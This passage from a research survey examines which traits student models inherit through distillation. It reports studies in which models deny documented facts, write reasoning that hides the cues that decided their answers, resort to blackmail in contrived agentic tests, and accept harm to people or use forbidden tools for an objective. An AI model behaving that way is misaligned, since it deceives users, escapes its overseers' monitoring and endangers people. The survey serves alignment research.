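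The evidence comes from one model, and consistent answers do not always reflect belief. The model could also read its secret aims in its instructions. Training made it less likely to obey those instructions when a user contradicted them (compliance fell from 72 to 61 per cent), so some of its confessions may reflect weaker obedience. It still pursued the secret aims as successfully as before.

### Censorship that passed and censorship that did not

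A dishonest habit is easier for a student model to copy than honesty. The student can learn to deny an event regardless of what it believes, because the denial is only a pattern in its outputs.

In July 2026 an independent researcher tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model that often refuses to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, or repeats official claims about them. As the student, the researcher used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had only been pretrained, and trained it on Qwen's answers to about 20,000 ordinary prompts. A judge model then checked the student's answers to 90 questions about topics sensitive in China and counted how many documented facts the student actively denied.

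Before training, the Llama student denied about 1 per cent of the facts, and Qwen denied about 44 per cent. After training, the student denied about 35 per cent. Almost nothing in the training data directly explained the increase. A filter found only 4 China-sensitive examples among the 20,000, and this student was trained without them.

The researcher then wrote 660 prompts about China and added them, with a model's answers, to the ordinary training data. When the answers came from Qwen, the student's rate of denial rose to about 48 per cent. When Google's Gemma 3 supplied honest answers, the rate fell to about 5 per cent. The added prompts made up only about 3 per cent of the training data, so a small amount of text about China outweighed what the student had learned from the rest.

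It is unclear how the habit passed from teacher to student. The two models came from different families, so the kind of subliminal learning that depends on shared weights is unlikely. Phantom transfer, in which unrelated models pick up a preference from faint associations in ordinary text, is a closer parallel. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content in the data may be responsible. It is also unclear whether the student had learned to lie or had acquired false beliefs, because the measure counts denials of facts and nobody checked whether the student still represented those facts as true.

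That same month, a test by the San Francisco company CTGT found no transfer of censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) describe training GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a China-sensitive question with a similar one about another country, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Judge models from four American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the difference within each pair showed whether a model treated China differently.

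On the 76 political pairs, DeepSeek's average gap was 45.5 points. The student's gap was −1.4, compared with 0.4 before training. The student's average score on the sensitive questions was 14, slightly below the original model's 16, so its small gap was not the result of becoming evasive about everything.

| | Llama student of Qwen | GPT-OSS student of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 3 billion parameters, pretrained only | 120 billion parameters, already trained as an assistant |
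| Training data | Answers to 20,000 varied prompts | Financial reasoning |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Gap in censorship score between matched questions |
| Teacher | About 44% | 45.5 |
| Student before training | About 1% | 0.4 |
| Student after training | About 35% | −1.4 |

The two results are compatible. The Llama model had no settled way of answering questions, so it learned one from Qwen, while GPT-OSS already had its own way of discussing Chinese politics. Calculations about options and cash flows also leave much less room for a teacher's political slant than answers to varied prompts do. And DeepSeek's text may have changed GPT-OSS little overall, since Yu and colleagues got the same financial score by training the model on its own corrected reasoning. But the studies differ in students, data and measures, so they can't show which difference matters most. Training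 the pretrained Llama model on financial reasoning, and GPT-OSS on a censored teacher's general answers, would help separate them.

CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the models it sells do not use Chinese models, and it built this student only for research. Semafor also notes that the work covers a single teacher-student pair and does not establish why the censorship did not pass to the student. The company has published its prompts and evaluation code, so others can check the result.

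There is some evidence of transfer from a DeepSeek teacher too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues (2025), who found that R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. However, some of those students started from Qwen models and may have had some of the censorship before distillation. In the July 2026 experiment, the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B already showed considerable censorship, so the researcher chose a Llama student.

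### Soft labels and later repairs

Distillation might also reduce hallucination by giving the student a better training signal. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that ordinary labels encourage hallucination because they treat one next word as certain and every alternative as wrong. They fine-tuned three students on general instructions, with and without the token probabilities of a larger teacher from the same family, and then had them summarise news articles.

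The two main measures of whether a summary stays within its article are factual consistency and factual rate. A model scores factual consistency by checking the summary against the article. A classifier scores factual rate from how much the student attended to the article while writing. The table shows each score, in per cent, for students trained without and with the teacher's probabilities. When used, these probabilities had the same weight in the loss as the ordinary labels.

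| Student | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, BBC | Factual rate, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.3 → 87.4 | 94.8 → 94.4 | 73.8 → 75.2 | 91.2 → 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 93.5 → 93.8 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.3 → 92.5 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

Consistency rose in all six comparisons, but by less than 2 points, and the factual rate fell in three. Many of these changes are no larger than the variation between training runs. The test also avoids the main difficulty of honesty in a weaker student, because the article supplies all the facts the student needs. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether soft labels stop a student from inventing facts when it must rely on its own knowledge.

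Another approach corrects the student after distillation. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, proposed a method for developers who no longer have the distillation data. It uses pairs of true and false answers, such as that fortune cookies originated in San Francisco or in China. A single update makes the true answers more likely, while a sample of other text helps to keep the rest of the student's behaviour unchanged:

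$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} \approx \theta_{\text{distilled}} - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta_{\text{distilled}}).$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the loss on the pairs, and $\beta$ sets the size of the step. The matrix $G$, estimated from the other text, measures how much changing the weights would alter the student's predictions on that text. Its inverse shrinks the update in the directions that would alter those predictions most, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

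The repair improved the students' relative preference for true answers by 1.6 to 6.1 per cent on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Their ability to predict ordinary text changed by less than 1 per cent. The students were very small by current standards, with up to 760 million parameters for GPT-2 and 1.2 billion for Qwen. Shubham and colleagues compared the likelihoods of prepared answers and did not test answers the students wrote themselves. They also report no scores for the teachers, so the results do not show how much truthfulness the students lost in distillation.

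The repair targets truthfulness, so its training pairs match the truth whether or not the student believes it. A student that believes fortune cookies come from China learns to say they come from San Francisco. That answer is correct, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, the version that trained the model on truths it did not believe mostly failed to make it honest about anything else.

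## Faithfulness of written reasoning

A student can write reasoning like its teacher's and still reach its answers in another way, because the training loss does not depend on how it reaches them. For a question $x$, a teacher's trace $r$ and the answer $a$ that follows it, the loss for sampled-text distillation has two parts:

$$L = -\log q(r \mid x) - \log q(a \mid x, r).$$

The first term of the loss trains the student to write the trace, and the second trains it to give the answer after the trace. The student can lower the second term by working out the answer from the trace or by getting it directly from the question. Suppose the trace for 17 × 24 is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408". A student that has memorised the product and a student that adds 340 and 68 can write the same text and have the same loss. A researcher can distinguish them by changing 68 to 78 in the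 trace and letting each student finish from there. The student that adds will answer 418, and the other will still answer 408.

The teacher's trace may also omit something that influenced its answer, such as a hint in the prompt, and the student then trains on the incomplete trace. Even a perfectly faithful trace shows what determined the teacher's answer, but something else may determine the student's.

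### Influence and faithfulness

A reasoning trace is influential if it changes the answer, and faithful if it reports what determined the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested eight models for both properties. Three were instruction-tuned, two (QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B) had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and three were DeepSeek-R1 students with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects including common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. Earlier research had found that written reasoning hardly improves accuracy on most of these tasks.

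To measure influence, the researchers split each trace into steps $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and made the model answer immediately after each one. They recorded the probability it gave to the answer $a$ that it eventually chose:

$$c_i = q(a \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, N.$$

The first value, $c_0$, is the model's confidence before any reasoning. If this confidence trajectory is flat, the text probably changed little, and if it rises, the text moved the model toward its answer.

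Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by planting a cue that pointed to a randomly chosen answer. The cue was either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer or a block of metadata that appeared to contain the answer key. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the trace acknowledged the cue as a reason. A trace that only mentioned the cue did not count.

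Written reasoning that influenced a model's answer was not always faithful, and faithful reasoning did not always have much influence. On common-sense questions, R1's 7-billion-parameter student often switched to the cued answer without acknowledging the cue, but its confidence in that answer rose as it wrote, so the unfaithful text did influence the answer. When QwQ-32B acknowledged a cue on science questions, its text was faithful about the cue but had little influence, because the model's confidence in the cued answer was typically high before it wrote anything and changed little afterwards.

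### How R1's students use their traces

R1's students changed their initial answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 25 per cent for the instruction-tuned models. The students' confidence often rose sharply near the end of the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their written reasoning.

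The 65 per cent figure probably overstates this dependence. Before reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter student got 19 per cent of the common-sense questions right, about what guessing among five options would give. After reasoning, it got 86 per cent. But the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size and family got 87 per cent without reasoning. The student probably had most of the knowledge too, but could not express it when forced to answer at once, because training on long traces gives it no practice at that. A random first guess among five options differs from the final answer 80 per cent of the time, however little the reasoning contributes. On reading-comprehension questions, which the same student could answer immediately, it scored 86 per cent both before and after reasoning.

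The next table shows the faithfulness scores. Each score is the share of switches to the cued answer that were acknowledged in the trace, adjusted for switches expected by chance.

| Model | Professor, common sense | Professor, science | Metadata, common sense | Metadata, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B, reinforcement learning | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
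| Qwen3-32B, reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| R1's student, 32 billion | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| R1's student, 8 billion | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| R1's student, 7 billion | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

All three students acknowledged the professor cue about as often as the models trained by reinforcement learning. They acknowledged the metadata cue less often, and the two smaller students almost never did. The instruction-tuned model rarely acknowledged either cue, so training on R1's traces may have taught the students to mention some influences. But the students were not trained from instruction-tuned models, and those models' shorter traces leave less room to mention a cue.

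Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test R1 itself, so their results cannot show whether its students are more or less faithful than their teacher. The smaller students may have copied the omission if R1 also leaves its use of metadata out of its written reasoning, but if R1 usually mentions it, they have not learned to do so.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that an earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), which used six kinds of hint, found that R1 acknowledged 39 per cent of the hints that changed its answer. But it also reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference between R1's score in one study and its student's score in another could therefore come from the classification method.

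Young tested 12 open models, none of them distilled from R1, and found that model family and training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements of what influenced the model in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Developers of closed models often hide the traces, and a student trained only on the final answers would get far fewer examples of such acknowledgements.

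### Training on wrong and irrelevant traces

If a student learns to reason by following what its teacher's traces mean, traces that make no sense should teach it little. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* by damaging traces in various ways. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, and the student, Qwen2.5-32B, were the same size, but the teacher was better at reasoning. Each training set had about 4,600 traces. The table gives the student's average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

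| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before distillation) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70 per cent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

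Training on wrong answers lowered the student's score by only 3.2 points, and solving three fewer AIME problems accounts for 2.5 of those. Removing the sentences with "wait" and similar words lowered the score by about as much, so those words can't be responsible for most of the gain from training. Disrupting the order of the steps lowered it much more. After training on shuffled steps, the student began more than 92 per cent of its responses with a phrase such as "Alternatively", even though it had not yet proposed anything.

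Students tolerated many false details in a trace as long as enough of it still made sense, but when every digit was random, they could hardly solve anything. The paper's subtitle, which says that structure matters and content does not, therefore goes too far.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of right and wrong answers with students from three model families. Students trained only on traces with wrong answers reached 97.7 per cent of the mathematics accuracy of those trained on correct traces. Yu and colleagues also tested one 4-billion-parameter student on the problems it had trained on. Its accuracy rose from 13.1 to 34.6 per cent after training on wrong answers to those problems, compared with 36.4 per cent after training on right answers to a largely overlapping set, so it had evidently learned a way of working rather than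 the answers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on a stronger model's wrong-answer traces can improve a student more than training on correct solutions written by people. As in Lippmann and Yang's experiments, though, many steps in the wrong-answer traces may still be correct, so none of these results shows that meaning is irrelevant.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University removed the connection between trace and problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The teacher was A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step of a trace. The "swapped" training set paired each maze with its own correct path but a different maze's trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, with the traces written as English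 sentences. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training text | From scratch, familiar mazes | From scratch, new maze type | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, new maze type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped traces, correct paths | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

For the models trained from scratch, irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones, although none of the traces those models then wrote was valid. For Qwen3-8B, irrelevant traces were slightly worse than no traces, while correct traces helped it with the new maze type. Irrelevant traces did more harm on a third type, with open caves, where Qwen3-8B solved 38.1 per cent of mazes after training on them and 61.5 per cent after training on paths only. The two experiments are largely consistent, as Valmeekam and colleagues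 describe them, only when the results are compared with Qwen3-8B before this training. The Qwen3-8B result is more relevant to developers, who normally distil into a pretrained student.

Later work from the group suggests that the meaning of a trace matters more when a problem is long. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026). With swapped traces, a model solved nearly every problem that needed up to four operations, but only 20 per cent of those that needed fifteen. On problems longer than any in training, it scored 16 to 17 per cent, close to the 15 per cent or so it would have scored by always answering zero. Apparently, a model can do a short calculation while writing irrelevant text, but it needs relevant text to do a long one.

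Training a model only on valid traces did not guarantee that it would write valid ones either. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of its right answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, an error a reader could easily miss.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained students, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, to answer questions about a text using either correct or deliberately false intermediate steps. Neither kind of step consistently gave higher accuracy. False steps gave higher accuracy than correct ones on questions about overlapping dates, but lower accuracy on real search queries. On a third set of questions, they slightly raised one student's accuracy and lowered the other's.

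These experiments measure whether a trace is valid, meaning that it correctly derives the answer. Puduppully and colleagues stress that validity differs from faithfulness. A valid trace can be a justification the model wrote after settling on its answer, and an invalid one can be an accurate record of a mistaken step the model used. But the experiments do show that a student can become more accurate without its traces becoming valid. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a practical case in which distillation raised a student's accuracy on medical questions but made its individual reasoning steps less factually reliable.

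How the teacher produced a trace can also affect the student, even if the final answer is correct. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares traces from a teacher that had already seen the answer with traces from one that had not. Showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early and then justified it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. A developer who checks only the final answers would keep traces in which the teacher's text did not produce its answer.

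### Attention to the same key sentences

A student might acquire some of its teacher's process if it learns to use the same parts of a trace. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the models' attention. Earlier research had found that some attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, concentrate on a few sentences that strongly affect the rest of a trace. These sentences often state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step. Hartman and colleagues scored each sentence by how much attention such heads gave it.

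The teacher was R1's 7-billion-parameter student, and the new student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both read the same 128 traces by the teacher. The rank correlation between their sentence scores rose after distillation, from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on general-knowledge questions. In mathematics, the number of sentences that appeared in both models' top five also rose, from roughly 2.5 to 2.9.

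Most of the agreement existed before distillation, probably because some sentences are more informative than others to any competent language model. The study covers one pair of models and has no control student trained on another teacher's traces, so the increase may reflect practice with long reasoning in general. Even when both models attend to the same sentences, their traces can be unfaithful, because they could still omit a cue that decided the answer.

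### Whether a weaker student is easier to read

A strong model may be able to answer immediately and still write out reasoning it doesn't need. A weaker student that can't answer without intermediate steps has to do more of its computation in the text, where a person or another model can check it. Distillation could therefore produce a student whose written reasoning is more informative than its teacher's.

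In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison of a teacher with its own students. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in a trace. They also used another language model, the monitor, to check whether the text so far indicated an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor finds one in the text, the model has probably settled on it without indicating it.

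On general-knowledge questions, R1 often kept writing out its reasoning when the probe could already predict its answer. Asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, although the probe had predicted its answer with over 90 per cent confidence from the start. On hard science questions, the predictions of the probe and the monitor improved together, as expected if the model is working out the answer in the text.

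Boppana and colleagues then tested students of R1, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the general-knowledge questions. The gap between probe and monitor was narrower in the smaller models, especially in the first half of the trace, which supports the idea that weaker students are easier to read. However, R1's gap closed faster as it wrote. The study also used a later release of R1 than the one that taught the students, and it did not test the students as they were before distillation. The narrower gap could therefore come from size rather than distillation.

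The same study gives another reason to doubt the 65 per cent figure. As the students wrote out their reasoning, the probe got better at predicting their final answers, but their forced early answers did not become better predictors. A forced answer can therefore miss information already present in the student model.

A small gap between probe and monitor means that the text shows the answer at about the time the model reaches it, but the text may still not show why the model chose it. In tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, R1's two smaller students seemed to need written reasoning more than the largest student did, because without it they were close to guessing on most tasks. Yet they acknowledged the metadata cue in at most 7 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 41 per cent for the largest. A cue can determine which answer a model argues for without appearing in the argument. *Correlation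 or Causation* (2025) also reports that distilled models rely more on irrelevant features of a problem than models trained by reinforcement learning do, so a reader may miss more of the influences on their answers.

People also find R1-style traces harder to follow than simple rule-based ones. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 participants to rate four kinds of trace on a five-point scale. On the questions about clarity, R1's traces scored between 3.3 and 3.5, and the rule-based traces between 4.5 and 4.9. Yet training on R1's traces produced the most accurate student in most of their comparisons.

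To test whether weaker students' written reasoning is more faithful, researchers would have to give the same cues to a teacher, to students of several sizes trained on its traces, and to each student before distillation, and have the same judge assess all the responses. They would also have to edit steps in the traces to see how often the answers change, and use questions that each model finds about equally hard. If weaker students are more faithful, then as students get smaller, edits should change more of their answers, and their traces should mention more of the cues that swayed them. If only the first happens, smaller students depend more on their written reasoning, but it doesn't disclose more of what determined their answers. If both differences disappear on equally hard questions, the cause is how hard the task is for the model, and a strong teacher's reasoning would be just as faithful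 on problems it found difficult.

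## Goal-directed behaviour

An agent may delete old log files because of an action pattern, a disposition or a goal. An action pattern would be a learned habit of calling the deletion tool whenever a task mentions logs. A disposition would be a tendency to choose irreversible actions whenever a task leaves the choice open, whether the agent is handling files, accounts or database records. A goal might be to free disk space, in which case the agent would compress the logs if somebody disabled the deletion tool, and would leave them alone if the disk had plenty of room.

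Action patterns pass easily from teacher to student. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on records of Claude fixing software. The student used the teacher's full range of actions but relied more heavily on a few. The paper suggests that copying the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, but the evidence is thin, since successful runs shared 20.4 per cent of the teacher's tool-use patterns and failed runs shared 19.3 per cent.

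### Two goals that fit the same demonstrations

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

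That agent learned by reinforcement learning, but imitation leaves the same ambiguity. Imagine a corridor of ten squares with a coin on square 10. A teacher that wants the coin and a teacher that wants to reach the end both step right on every square, so they produce the same demonstrations $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid D)}{P(\text{end} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{coin})}{P(D \mid \text{end})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}.$$

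The two goals explain the demonstrations equally well, so a million more like them would not show the student which goal the teacher has. What the student learns depends on its prior inclinations, and it may learn neither goal, since the rule "step right" also fits. A single demonstration can rule out one of the goals if the two lead to different moves. For example, if the coin is on square 4 and the teacher is on square 6, a teacher that wants the coin steps left, while a teacher with the other goal steps right.

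*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit an expert's demonstrations equally well even with unlimited data. More varied training situations can help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the CoinRun experiment in which placing coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the training levels was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in a level.

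A teacher can also reduce the ambiguity by giving its reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up an unethical way of achieving its assigned goal. Misaligned behaviour in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts was also more likely to reason about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave.

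When training responses state a reason for a behaviour, the content of that reason may not explain all of its effect. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box. The model then boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions. Adding a sentence to each training response saying that the model always boxes its answer raised this to 94.5 per cent. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead, which said that the question belonged to a larger set, raised it to 62.5 per cent. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the second result.

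### Blackmail that followed the teacher

In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal study of why filtering training data so often fails to remove unwanted behaviour. The study covered three behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressing doubt that the year was 2026 when summarising recent documents, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived agentic test.

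The team started from the pretrained version of the model and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts drawn from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show these behaviours. They varied only the source of the answers to these prompts. One set of answers came from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, two came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and the fourth was the original Olmo 3 answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

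Blackmail and doubt about the date persisted in students trained on Gemini's answers but not in those trained on other teachers' answers. Since the prompts and the student model were the same, the answers must have caused the difference. The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often. When the team replaced Gemini's usual training prompts with Olmo's, distress fell and hardly depended on the teacher.

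To find the answers responsible, the team next picked out 540 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer involved role-play, which they suspected of causing blackmail, and 734 where an answer mentioned a date. They then deleted these prompts or swapped their answers. The same pattern held for blackmail with the role-play prompts and for doubt about the date with the date prompts.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Behaviour | Score in the example below |
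|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present | 0.9 |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent | 0.1 |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Still present | 1.0 |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Still absent | 0.0 |

Replacing 5 to 7 per cent of the answers could introduce or remove the behaviour, yet deleting them changed almost nothing. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose each of Gemini's answers pushes the student toward blackmail with a strength of 1, and each of Olmo's with a strength of 0. Suppose also that the student's behaviour in the blackmail test depends on a weighted average of these strengths, with a weight of 0.9 on the role-play answers and 0.1 on the rest. Replacing Gemini's role-play answers with Olmo's lowers the average from 1 to 0.1. If the role-play answers are deleted instead, Gemini's other answers carry all the weight and the average stays at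 1.

The example assumes that Gemini's ordinary answers also push the student toward blackmail, which is surprising. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play, and that the student acquires this inclination. But nearly every set of answers they swapped affected blackmail to some degree. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset increased it, so role-play can't be the only cause. Doubt about the date had a narrower source, since only the prompts with dates affected it more than a random selection of the same size would have.

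### A replication with open models

The independent researcher who tested the transfer of Chinese censorship repeated the blackmail experiment in July 2026. The teacher was Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which blackmailed almost every time. The main student was Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model that had already been trained to chat. The researcher trained it on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts from the Olmo collection, 844 of which appeared to involve role-play.

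| Training data | Nemotron's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B instead | 8.7% |

Deletion again had no effect, while replacement removed most of the increase. Qwen3.5-9B itself blackmailed in 2 per cent of runs. The transfer also occurred in three training runs, with rates from 21 to 31 per cent.

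Nemotron has 120 billion parameters, about four times as many as its teacher, so in this case the smaller model taught the larger one. Two smaller students showed no clear transfer. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model engaged with the scenario but blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of runs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model blackmailed once in 30 runs, but many of its responses were gibberish, so it may have been too weak for the test to show anything about its dispositions.

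In a second experiment, distress did pass from teacher to student, unlike in DeepMind's study. The researcher chose Gemma 3 as the teacher because it expresses unusually strong negative emotion when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Its Qwen student became more negative than a student of Llama, even after a filter had removed every training answer with a trace of negative emotion. The student's average score was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a stricter filter that removed about twice as many answers lowered it only to 0.63. The effect was mild and came mostly from responses that scored 1 or 2. Even the student's most despairing responses were much less intense than the teacher's.

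The researcher also tested whether the student identified as Gemma and was imitating descriptions of Gemma from its pretraining data. When the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but remained just as negative.

### Harm avoidance passed on through science answers

The prompts in these experiments were varied enough for a teacher's character to show, but Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used only correct answers to science and other technical questions. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios that ended in a decision. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of an operational objective, and the other learned to avoid that risk. The training hardly changed either version's general knowledge scores or its refusals of harmful requests.

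Both versions and the original model then answered 16,364 questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly, so each teacher's data covered the same questions. The students came from three other models: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

Tang and Yen tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between its objective and people's safety. In one scenario, an AI running a delivery fleet can halve delivery times, but doing so carries a 5 per cent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm. The on-policy rows come from distillation on 6,943 questions.

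| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers themselves | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 7.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% | 9.1 |

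The students trained on answers reproduced 88 and 75 per cent of the gap between their teachers. Ministral-8B showed the same ordering. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to pursue an objective when only property was at stake, so they had learned to balance caution and results differently. On-policy distillation produced smaller but statistically significant gaps, although the students never saw any text the teacher had written.

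A second pair of teachers, based on Mistral Small, influenced their students much less. Ministral-8B again followed the expected order, but with smaller differences. Qwen2.5-7B followed it only partly, and the Granite students hardly differed. The two Mistral versions differed by 26.8 points on harm avoidance, nearly as much as the Qwen versions, so the weaker influence was not due to a smaller difference between the teachers. Tang and Yen did not find the cause.

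Part of the signal in the Qwen teachers' text was in divergence tokens, the roughly 2 per cent of positions where the two versions would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Such tokens can also carry a preference for an animal through number lists. Excluding them from the loss reduced the gap between the two students from 27.7 to 19.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 in Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions barely reduced the gap in Qwen2.5-7B and did not reduce it in Granite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence tokens mattered mainly for caution. Without them, the harm-avoiding teacher's student fell from 58.7 to 51.3 per cent, while the other student stayed at about 31.

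The gap also remained when another model paraphrased every answer. Later training on people's preferences for safer answers made all the students more cautious, but those of the harm-accepting teacher remained 7 to 13 points less cautious than those of the original teacher.

The students' choices of tools gave some evidence of a wider disposition. In a test where the permitted method kept failing and the forbidden tool's name made its harm obvious, students of the harm-accepting teacher used that tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. The results were less consistent when the same tool had a harmless name. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests was not consistently related to which teacher they had.

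### A teacher that only scores

Tang and Yen built their on-policy test on two earlier findings that traits can pass through on-policy distillation, one by Shah and colleagues (2026) and the other by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026). The second paper, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, directly compared on-policy distillation with other forms. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models to give harmful responses on one narrow subject and kind of task, such as medical advice. They then used these models to teach copies of the original model on harmless prompts, so teacher and student shared a base model.

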